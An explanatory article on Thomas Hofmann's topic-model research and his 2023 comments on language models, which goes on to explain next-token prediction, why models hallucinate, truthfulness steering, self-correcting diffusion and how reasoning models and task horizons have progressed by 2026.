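# Thomas Hofmann on what large language models can and cannot do

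## Who Thomas Hofmann is and where he has spoken about language models

Thomas Hofmann is a computer scientist and professor of data analytics at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university. Computer scientists know him for probabilistic latent semantic analysis, a 1999 method that finds the topics in a collection of documents from the words that occur together in them. He was a director of engineering at Google for about eight years. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has commented for a general readership on large language models, the kind of program behind the chatbot.

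A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. It learns to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers usually train it further to answer requests. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hallucination is a model's fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources.

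### Career

Hofmann was born in Bergisch Gladbach, Germany, in 1966 and received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Bonn in 1997. He then held postdoctoral posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. According to ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish research institute that lists him as an associate scientist, he joined Brown University in Rhode Island in 1999 and received tenure there in 2004. Coursalytics, a directory of executive courses and their teachers, reports that he moved to the Technical University of Darmstadt that same year. There he also directed an institute for publication and information systems that was part of Fraunhofer, the German network for applied research.

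He had meanwhile co-founded Recommind, in 2000 according to ELLIS Alicante and in 2001 according to Coursalytics. The company sold software for e-discovery, which means searching an organisation's electronic files for material relevant to a lawsuit. This was close to his research, since lawyers looking for evidence rarely know which words the people under investigation used. The software company OpenText bought Recommind in 2016.

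In 2006 Hofmann joined the leadership of Google's engineering centre in Zurich. He left in early 2014 to return to academic work and has been a full professor at ETH since April of that year. He also co-founded 1plusX, a Swiss firm that supplies marketing technology to publishers and advertisers. His recent research includes work with Piera Riccio and Nuria Oliver, published in 2024, on how platforms' algorithms censor nudity in art.

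(He is not Thomas F. Hofmann, the food chemist who became president of the Technical University of Munich.)

### Probabilistic latent semantic analysis

A search program that only matches words misses a document about cars when the user types "automobile", and it returns river guides to someone who wants a bank loan. A well-known remedy in the 1990s was latent semantic analysis, or LSA. It starts with a large table that has a row for each document, a column for each word and a count in each cell. It then uses linear algebra to reduce the table to a few hundred dimensions or fewer, so that two documents can be rated as similar even if they share no words.

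Hofmann thought the idea useful and its foundations poor. His own version dates from 1999, and the paper that sets it out went online later as Hofmann's *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (2013). His complaint was that LSA picks its compressed table by minimising squared errors, which makes little sense for word counts. The compressed table can even contain negative numbers, and nobody can say what a negative number of occurrences means. He replaced the linear algebra with a statistical model built around a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that one has to infer from data. Here the latent variable is the topic to which each occurrence of a word belongs. The model is one line long:

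$$P(d,w) = \sum_{z} P(z)\,P(d|z)\,P(w|z)$$

The letter *d* stands for a document, *w* for a word and *z* for a topic. We can imagine picking one word occurrence at random from the whole collection.

- $P(d,w)$ is the probability that the occurrence is the word *w* in the document *d*.
- $P(z)$ is the probability that it belongs to topic *z*, so a large topic has a large $P(z)$.
- $P(d|z)$ is the probability that an occurrence from topic *z* sits in document *d*.
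- $P(w|z)$ is the probability that an occurrence from topic *z* is the word *w*.

The sum runs over all the topics, and a person has to choose how many there are beforehand. The formula makes the strong assumption that once the topic is known, the document has no further influence on which word appears.

Take a collection of two documents, a report on mortgages and a guide to river walks, and two topics. The numbers are invented.

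| | Finance | Rivers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the topic | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the mortgage report, given the topic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the river guide, given the topic | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the word "bank", given the topic | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For "bank" in the mortgage report, the finance topic contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.027 and the rivers topic contributes 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0008. Their sum, $P(d,w)$, is 0.0278. Finance accounts for 0.027 of it, so the probability that "bank" has its financial sense in the report is about 97%. In the river guide, the two contributions are 0.003 and 0.0072, so the riverside sense is 71% probable. The second result is less certain because finance is the bigger topic and "bank" is more frequent in it.

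In practice, an algorithm called expectation maximization finds the table of probabilities from the word counts alone. It starts from provisional values and alternates two steps. The first step uses the calculation just made to split each word in each document among the topics. The second uses those splits to correct the table. Suppose "bank" occurs ten times in the report and five times in the guide. The algorithm assigns 97% of the ten and 29% of the five to finance, about 11.2 occurrences, and the remaining 3.8 to rivers. It does the same for every word, then divides by each topic's total to get new values for the bottom row of the table. It corrects the other rows in a similar way and starts again. The algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. A person also has to name the topics, here "finance" and "rivers", after looking at each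 one's most probable words.

A model with this many adjustable numbers can fit the quirks of the documents it was trained on and then do badly on others. To counter this, Hofmann made the splits more even. He raised each topic's contribution to a power below one before dividing, and kept lowering that power as long as results on held-back data improved. With a power of one half, the share for the financial sense of "bank" in the mortgage report would drop from 97% to about 85%.

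He tried the method on 1,568 abstracts of papers about clustering, using 128 topics and giving the model only word counts, with no dictionary. The word "segment" ranked near the top of two topics. One also included "imag", "textur" and "tissu" (the program had cut words down to their stems), and the other included "speaker", "speech" and "signal". The model gave the image topic a probability of 0.951 for "segment" in an abstract on medical imaging, and the speech topic a probability of 0.867 for the same word in an abstract on signals from unknown speakers.

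Hofmann also tested whether this helps people find documents. He used four standard collections in which human judges had marked which documents were relevant to each query. The figures are average precision, the percentage of returned documents that were relevant, averaged over nine settings from a short list of results to a nearly exhaustive one.

| Collection | Plain word matching | LSA | Hofmann's method |
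|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (1,033 abstracts) | 44.3 | 51.7 | 63.9 |
| Aeronautics (1,400) | 29.9 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| Computing (3,204) | 17.9 | 16.0 | 22.9 |
| Library science (1,460) | 12.7 | 12.8 | 18.8 |

The gains are large, and they appear even on the two collections where LSA did worse than plain matching. They are probably somewhat overstated, because for each collection he reported the best of five model sizes and set the weight given to plain matching by hand, although he also gave LSA its best size. The plain matching was also a simple kind, using raw word counts.

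*Assessing Wikipedia-Based Cross-Language Retrieval Models* (2014), a study of search across languages, calls the method the first latent variable model to be widely used for grouping and retrieving documents. A known weakness is that every document in the collection needs its own set of topic values, so the model grows with the collection and has no ready description of a new document. Hofmann worked around this for search queries by keeping the topics' vocabularies fixed and estimating only the new text's mixture of topics. In 2003 David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan dealt with the problem more thoroughly in latent Dirichlet allocation, which adds a general rule for how documents mix their topics. Jordan had worked with Hofmann on the earlier model from which the 1999 method developed.

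Hofmann's method is close to ChatGPT in one respect. He fitted his model by making the words that occur in the documents as probable as possible, and developers first train a large language model on the same principle, applied to the next token. He scored his models by perplexity, a measure that researchers still use for language models. It is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose from, so lower is better. On the medical abstracts, a baseline that used only overall word frequencies had a perplexity of 3,073. LSA reduced it to 1,647 and Hofmann's method to 936.

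The differences are much bigger, and the main one is word order. The 1999 method ignores it (an approach called "bag of words"), so it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same document. It also treats every occurrence of a word within one document alike. In a news story about a robber who runs out of a bank and swims to the far bank of the river, both uses of "bank" get the same split between finance and rivers, because the formula uses only the document and the word. A large language model works through the tokens in sequence, and what it computes for a word depends on the words around it. Hofmann's method also doesn't write text. Drawing words from its topics at random would produce a list of related words with no grammar.

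Still, the paper bears on what he said much later. It opens with the gap between what someone has written and what the writer meant or referred to, and it calls learning the meaning and use of words from a body of text a fundamental problem. When Hofmann writes that the model identifies the correct meaning of "segment", he means that it assigns the word to the right topic. A program can identify meaning in this modest sense without any access to images or speech.

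### Public comments since ChatGPT

Only one comment by Hofmann on language models since November 2022 has been found, though there may well be others in the Swiss press and recorded talks. It is in *Being human*, a 2023 article in ETH's magazine *Globe* (issue 23/03). The article is about what generative AI (software that produces text or images) means for work and for how people see themselves.

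Hofmann covers the technical side of the piece, which he shares with Gudela Grote, an ETH professor of work psychology who talks mostly about employees and accountability. He is impressed by how fast generative AI is developing, but adds that other forms of automation probably bring even more value. He calls reliability a weak point, because the models learn from fiction as well as fact, and he observes that a machine has no feelings or experiences of its own to put into words. Globe also reports that he took an interest in philosophy as a student and now wonders whether intelligence has to be tied to biology.

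His most concrete example is programming. He says models built for it can generate, in a fraction of a second, code that might take him ten hours to write perfectly, though he doesn't say the model's code is perfect. The time saved is valuable for other things, he adds, but someone who used to enjoy a full day of programming won't be happy about the change.

This is limited evidence of anyone's views. Hofmann's employer owns the magazine, and the article has only a handful of quotations from him. It quotes him directly on truth, code and experience, but paraphrases the rest, including his point about fiction. It includes none of the qualifications he might have made in a long interview or lecture.

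It is also old. The chatbots named in Globe are ChatGPT and Bard, and Google had only recently released Bard. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, was already out, and Thomas Hidber of the University of Zurich mentioned it in a 2023 UZH News interview about chatbots at universities. Reasoning models, which learn by trial and reward to write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not reach the public until 2024.

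Language models have changed a lot in the three years since Hofmann made these remarks. *Erkenntnisse zu Sprachmodellen sind schnell überholt* ("Findings on language models are soon outdated"), a 2026 article in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche, reports on a Stanford University check of 50 often-cited findings about how the models behave. The researchers tested the findings against several generations of models and found 22 of them (44%) outdated. Those were published research results, so the figure doesn't directly apply to remarks in a magazine, and it doesn't show which of Hofmann's remarks have aged. His remark about truth seems the most likely to be outdated, since he said that language models "still" could not tell what is true. His remark about experience depends much less on which model was current in 2023.

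## How language models produce text and why they make false statements

Hofmann has publicly explained that language models are unreliable because they learn from fiction as well as fact. Globe adds that this mixture is useful for learning grammar and spelling, but it reports no step-by-step account from him of how a model writes, and no remedy for its errors. His explanation is correct but leaves out most of the mechanism by which models produce text, and that mechanism would lead to false statements even if every training text were true.

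### From text to the next token

A program first cuts the text into tokens, usually one for a common word and several for a rarer string. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. The model receives a number for each token, not the letters in it. This probably helps explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds the word contains.

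Next the model looks up each token's vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned during training. Tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. At this point "bank" has the same vector in a text about mortgages as in one about rivers.

The next step, attention, adds context to each token's vector. For each token, the model calculates how relevant every earlier token is, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the vector. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one position in the vectors stands for water. In "He swam to the river bank", "river" contributes 2 at that position, "swam" contributes 1 and the other words contribute nothing. If "bank" gives a weight of 0.7 to "river" and 0.2 to "swam", its water value rises by 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6. The vector now fits the riverside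 meaning of "bank" better than the financial one. In real models, single positions rarely have such clear meanings. A second calculation then transforms each vector separately. The two calculations together make up a layer, and a model has dozens of layers.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 4, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 71%, 26% and 4%. The program then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers can make the top token more likely by first dividing the scores by a number below one, called the temperature. With a temperature of 0.5, the top token's probability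 in the example rises to 88%.

Januschewsky (2026), in *Wie ein Sprachmodell das nächste Wort findet* ("How a language model finds the next word"), traced this process through the 24 layers of Qwen2.5. The prompt was "Ein Sprachmodell sagt immer das nächste" ("A language model always says the next"). The probability of the expected continuation, "Wort" ("word"), was close to zero for the first 22 layers and reached 34% by the end. This is a blogger's test of one sentence, and it applies the model's final scoring step to the unfinished vectors of earlier layers, so those layers may already have contained the answer in a form the method could not detect. Even with such a predictable ending, the model would choose another token about two times in three if it sampled directly from the final probabilities.

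The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, and the bar means "given all the tokens before it". For "Cats chase mice", again with invented numbers and one token per word:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Cats | 0.001 |
| Cats | chase | 0.02 |
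| Cats chase | mice | 0.3 |

The product is 0.000006. The perplexity, a measure Hofmann used for his topic models in 1999, is the cube root of one divided by that product, about 55. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's values to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

The formula does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. "Cats chase dragons" in a fairy tale affects the model in the same way as a sentence in an encyclopedia, which is the basis of Hofmann's point about fiction. But every probability depends on the preceding text, so a model can learn to continue "Once upon a time" differently from a census report. Fiction in the training data therefore does less harm than his remark might suggest, as long as the context makes clear which kind of text is wanted.

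Hofmann's remark about code written in a fraction of a second also simplifies the process. A model that writes token by token has to run once for each token, and a program that would take him ten hours to write probably has thousands of tokens, so seconds or minutes would be more realistic.

### What later training adds

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce a list of further questions, because its training data contains such lists. *Technische Grundlagen großer Sprachmodelle* ("Technical foundations of large language models"; Blüthgen, 2025), a Zurich radiologist's introduction for colleagues, compares pretraining to basic training. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers.

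Developers next train the model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a second model to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, a difference of one point means a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score better. This makes it more helpful and polite. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that such methods make models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, the score measures what people prefer, and people can prefer a confident wrong answer if they don't check it.

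For mathematics and programming, developers can train models on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts, a program checks the result or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models come from this kind of training. To count the letters in "DEEPSEEK", for instance, DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues report that it counts letters reliably. But reasoning cannot produce a person's birthday if the model never learned the date.

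### Why true training data would not prevent errors

Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave the wrong title and year for his doctoral dissertation. These are anecdotes about models available in May 2025, so they don't show how often the models of late 2026 hallucinate.

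The paper's theory has a wider reach. It starts from a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take it if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

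$|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is tiny. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because as long as there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would make the model fit the text better.

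If the model has no information about someone's birthday, it can only guess whether a proposed date is right, and it will be wrong about half the time. The formula then gives an error rate of nearly 100% when the model writes a date itself, which is what we'd expect from picking one of 365 dates at random.

The paper estimates how often this will happen using a method from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of future birthday questions will probably concern people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A model straight from pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The facts that appear once serve only to estimate how many others are missing, not to identify which ones the model will get wrong.

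The exact theorem subtracts corrections from the 20%, and they matter when there is little data. With $\delta$ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for a hundred million.

All this assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues treat false statements in the data as an additional cause, which they call "garbage in, garbage out", and this is the closest their paper comes to Hofmann's explanation. His explanation is compatible with the birthday argument, but the two suggest different remedies. Cleaner data would prevent the errors that come from fiction and mistakes, but the birthday argument implies that a large group of other errors would remain.

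*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, from which the birthday result comes, defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. If the source included novels, their inventions would count as facts, so the framework cannot show how much harm fiction in the training data does.

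The lower limit on errors does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a fixed set of stored answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it's a very poor model of human language. The lower limit applies to models that imitate the training text closely, and later training can move a model away from imitation. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that models hallucinate because they write one word at a time, as people also do. The result holds for any method of fitting the distribution of text.

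### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because developers want good results on well-known tests, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, might give some.

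Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 9 points with a threshold of 0.9 and 3 points with a threshold of 0.75 (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake).

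Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One answers "I don't know" to those 40, and the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 (threshold 0.5) | 60 | 40 |
| 3 (threshold 0.75) | 60 | −20 |

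Under the usual rule, the guesser looks better, although it makes 30 false statements and the other model makes none. Web search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing useful.

The arithmetic is sound, but whether it explains the behaviour of real models is less certain, because the paper includes no experiment showing that hallucinations fall when developers change the scoring. The rule also works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues give some evidence that it can. They reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning.

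This evidence is in tension with Hofmann's statement that language models can't tell what is true. If a model is right about 70% of the time on answers to which it assigns a 70% probability, it has some information about what is true, even if its written answers don't reveal it.

### Steering a model towards truthful answers

Hofmann's laboratory looked for such information soon afterwards. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, a paper with Hofmann as last author, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's internal vectors distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, and whether changing the vectors changes the answers. They used two versions each of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are small models by today's standards, with about seven billion adjustable values.

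For each concept they collected 512 example conversations, half with the concept and half without. They used three quarters to train a "probe", a simple formula that detects the concept from the vectors of the first 16 tokens of an answer, and the rest to test it. One kind of probe takes the average vector of the truthful answers and subtracts the average for the untruthful ones. The result is a direction, and one can add it to the model's vectors while it writes:

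$$h^{*} = h + \alpha w$$

The original vector is *h*, the direction is *w*, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the vector away from the concept. The researchers then rescale the new vector to the length of the original. For example, adding the direction (1, 0) with a strength of 2 to the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, gives (5, 4), whose length is about 6.4. Shrinking that back to a length of 5 gives roughly (3.9, 3.1).

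Steering for truthfulness worked best in Mistral, with changes to 24 of its 32 layers. Other language models, trained as judges, rated 78% of its answers truthful when the researchers steered it towards truthfulness and 22% when they steered it away. The improvement over the unsteered model was presumably smaller than the gap between those two figures. The researchers also picked the best of many settings using only 64 prompts, which tends to make the result look better than it is. When they steered too strongly, the model wrote gibberish.

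Other concepts were harder to steer. The team wanted an "appropriateness" direction that would make a model accept harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Their probes detected this concept with about 90% accuracy in the chat version of Llama 2, but steering along the direction mostly made models comply with everything or refuse everything. Truthfulness was the only concept for which better detection went with better steering.

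These results complicate what Hofmann told Globe. The models had an internal signal that separated truthful from untruthful answers, at least on questions like those in the test, and it affected what they wrote. But a probe can also pick up on the typical wording of popular misconceptions, and steering can't supply a missing fact, so it couldn't have given DeepSeek-V3 Kalai's birthday.

Later research supports the caution about steering. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), two older steering methods introduced new errors. One made a model describe Cam Newton, an American football player, as a Lakers basketball player, and the other made it credit him with inventing baseball. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that results for truthfulness varied by layer. In the fourth layer of a Llama model, adding the difference between the two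 averages had no positive effect on one of two datasets. A more modest use may be to read the signal without changing the vectors. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) reports two methods that use a model's internal vectors to estimate how far to trust its output, and finds that they work across several tasks and kinds of model.

### Models that can revise what they have written

A model that writes token by token can't change a token once it has written it. If it begins an answer with the wrong date, it writes the rest with that date as context. A reasoning model can write a correction later, but the mistake stays in the text. In *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, another paper with Hofmann as last author, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) tried a different way of generating text.

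Diffusion models learn to repair damaged data. Most image generators work like this, starting from random noise and cleaning it up step by step. For text, the usual method replaces more and more tokens with blanks, and the model learns to fill them in. It can fill in many blanks at once and in any order. However, it never learns to check whether a token already in the text is wrong, so it can't revise its text either.

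To solve this, the researchers replaced some tokens in the training texts with blanks and others with random wrong tokens. In one version, halfway through the process, about 40% of the tokens were intact, 40% were blank and 20% were random. The model then had to identify which of the visible tokens were wrong. After it had written a text, the researchers had it re-evaluate every position, make the replacement it rated most probable, and repeat this until nothing changed.

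In one example, the model had written that Mexico City is the largest city in France, and it changed "France" to "Mexico". In another, Alice had five apples, gave away two and was left with zero. The model changed "two" to "all of her" and kept the zero. This made the text consistent, but someone who had asked about giving away two apples would still not have the right answer.

The team measured quality by having a stronger model, Google's Gemma 2, calculate the perplexity of the generated texts. Correction improved it by up to 55%. Extra writing steps alone brought perplexity down to about 200, while correction took it below 100. The version trained only on blanks replaced just as many tokens but hardly improved, so the random wrong tokens seem to have taught the model to correct itself. But low perplexity means that Gemma 2 assigns the text a high probability, not that the text is true.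 The team says that the measure has many flaws, and their evidence for better factual accuracy consists of examples like Mexico City.

The method also made the small model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, where lower is better, rose from 23.05 with blanks only to 24.38 with 20% random tokens. The best of the team's small diffusion models used blanks only and reached 22.29, against 16.11 for a conventional model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. On seven multiple-choice tests, the conventional model averaged 41.0% and the best of the team's small diffusion models 39.3%. These models had 110 million adjustable values, far fewer than chatbots have, and the researchers saw only tentative signs that random tokens do less harm in larger models. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) continues this work with another training formula that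 combines blanks and random tokens.

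## Whether language models reason and understand, and where their limits lie

People who argue about whether a language model understands often mean different things by "understand". Some ask whether it can solve problems that are new to it. Others ask whether its internal vectors represent what a text is about, such as who is where in a story. Still others ask whether it has experiences, or at least some contact with the things its words refer to, which researchers call grounding. The answers can differ for the same system. For example, a chess program solves new problems but presumably feels nothing, and a street map represents a city but can't solve problems by itself.

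Four of Hofmann's remarks to Globe in 2023 bear on these questions.

| Remark | Reason he gives | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Models can write in a fraction of a second code that might take him ten hours | A comparison with his own work | Solving problems |
| Language models still can't tell what is true | They learn from fiction as well as fact | Representation |
| A machine has no feelings or experiences of its own to put into words | He offers it as an observation | Experience |
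| Does intelligence have to be tied to biology? | He asks this and gives no answer | Depends on what "intelligence" means |

Globe reports nothing from him about reasoning as such, creativity or what future models will be unable to do, and no known later statement shows a change of view. The word "still" in his remark about truth suggests, though, that he expected improvement.

### The argument from prediction

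A common argument that language models do not understand starts from how they work. Claus Beisbart, a philosopher of science at the University of Bern, made it in a June 2023 interview with the Swiss research magazine Horizonte. He said that behind ChatGPT there is only a language model based on which words are likely to follow one another, so the chatbot parrots what people have said most often on the internet. Hofmann's point about fiction is narrower, since a reader can learn from novels and still understand them.

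Beisbart is right about the training task, but the conclusion doesn't follow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones far outnumber the sentences on the internet, so almost any longer request is new, and the model has no most frequent continuation to repeat. Multiplication is a clearer example. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and the training data could not contain most of their products. A model that reliably gave the right product for any pair would therefore have to calculate, even if it had been trained only to predict the next token.

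Predicting the next word of a story can be similarly demanding, as in this example: "Anna puts the key in the red box. Ben carries the red box to the attic. Anna takes the blue box to the cellar. To get the key, Ben goes to the". A model that gives "attic" a high probability here, and the right place in thousands of similar stories, probably keeps track of which thing is where. Predicting text well can therefore require some model of what the text describes, but sometimes a shortcut may be enough. In this story, a program that picked the place mentioned together with Ben would also be right. Beisbart gives a similar example from image recognition, where a network that separates dogs from cats may respond mainly to the background.

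The evidence about what models represent is mixed. The steering experiments from Hofmann's laboratory suggest that models represent something about truth, but models also have a weakness called the reversal curse. A model that has learned from its training text that Lena Roth is the mayor of Birkental (an invented case) may be unable to say who the mayor of Birkental is. We would expect someone who had grasped the fact to manage both directions. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested recent models and found that the reversal curse and the difficulty with questions that require combining two facts have both weakened but still exist.

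Beisbart also cites a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook, receives Chinese texts and questions about them, and uses the rules to write acceptable answers. The person still doesn't understand Chinese, so acceptable answers don't prove understanding. A standard reply is that the person is only part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the person and the rulebook together. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. The thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, so more answers can't settle this dispute, and the experiment implies no limit on what a model can do.

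Beisbart's own account of human understanding is in some tension with this. He says the feeling of having understood something can deceive us, so philosophers try to link understanding to abilities. By that standard, a model's abilities are evidence of understanding. He also allows that a neural network might understand something one day.

### How models learned to work in steps

When Hofmann spoke to Globe, chatbots usually began their answers immediately. This limited them because a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many calculations one after another before producing the next token. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and someone swaps pairs of cups 200 times. A model that must name the final cup immediately can't follow the swaps one by one and would need a shortcut, such as first combining the swaps in pairs. If it writes down the ball's position after each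 swap, each step requires only the last position and the next swap.

Models could already imitate worked solutions from their training text. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made this much more useful, and OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In one common version, a program gives each attempt at a problem a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then compares each reward with those of the other attempts in the group:

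$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt *i*, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and *s* is its standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, *s* is zero, and programs treat this case separately. Every score is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

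Nobody has to show the model which steps to write. If attempts in which the model checks its result succeed more often, training makes such checks more common. But an attempt that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. The method also needs a way to check answers, which exists for equations and much of programming but not for a legal strategy or a novel.

It also undermines the claim that a model only repeats what people say most often. A reasoning model still writes one token at a time, but the last part of its training rewards success, however unusual the wording. A sceptic could object that such training only helps a model find faster what it could already find by luck, since a model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 200. But this objection is weaker for long problems. If a problem takes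 ten steps, raising the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 95% raises the model's success rate from about one in a thousand to 60%. For anyone using the model, that is a new ability, even if the model could already get each step right some of the time.

### New problems and long tasks in 2026

An unsolved problem is the clearest test of whether a model can help solve a new one. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next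 day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude can't have copied the proof from its training text, because no earlier proof existed.

Levent Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Several other academics in Switzerland and Germany had set firmer limits than Hofmann. In the June 2023 issue of Horizonte, the St. Gallen historian Caspar Hirschi said that AI could assemble the standard arguments, much like Wikipedia, but could not do research or establish connections. This no longer holds. Mathias Grote, a historian of science at Bielefeld University, found it hard to imagine that AI alone would ever make genuine scientific discoveries. Because Alpöge contributed to the proof, it doesn't strictly refute Grote,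 but his claim now depends mostly on the word "alone". The linguist Noah Bubenhofer told Nickl and Stöcklin in *Like a Swiss army knife* that ChatGPT was overrated as artificial intelligence and underrated as a language model. That was a fair description of the early chatbot, but it fits its successors less well.

Michael Hahn made a more technical claim in November 2025, when Saarland University (2025) quoted him as saying that current neural networks could not systematically apply logical rules. A year later, a neural network had helped to write millions of lines of Lean proofs, which apply logical rules systematically. However, Lean rejects invalid steps, and Hahn was talking about cases such as ruling out a disease because a symptom is absent, where no program checks each inference. His claim may still hold for a network that has to apply rules reliably without such help.

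Bernhard Riemann posed the question, so the proof also doesn't show that a model can find a good one. Johann-Mattis List, a linguist whose views the University of Passau reported, thinks people are still more creative at formulating scientific questions and dealing with unexpected situations. List adds that it is hard to say where the limits are, because every challenge improves the models.

For most work, which is less spectacular than a famous proof, the best evidence of a model's ability is the length of task it can complete. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder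 tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour on METR's earlier tasks, which were largely software tasks.

If we assume, as a rough simplification, that a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete a ten-hour programming task, the length Hofmann mentioned, about once in a thousand attempts. With a 27-hour horizon, it would succeed about 77% of the time. Hofmann's comparison was therefore generous to the models of 2023, unless he meant standard code of a kind they had often seen. It fits the models of late 2026 much better, except for his claim about finishing in a fraction of a second. But a 77% success rate falls short of the perfection he had in mind for his own code, and someone still has to find the failures.

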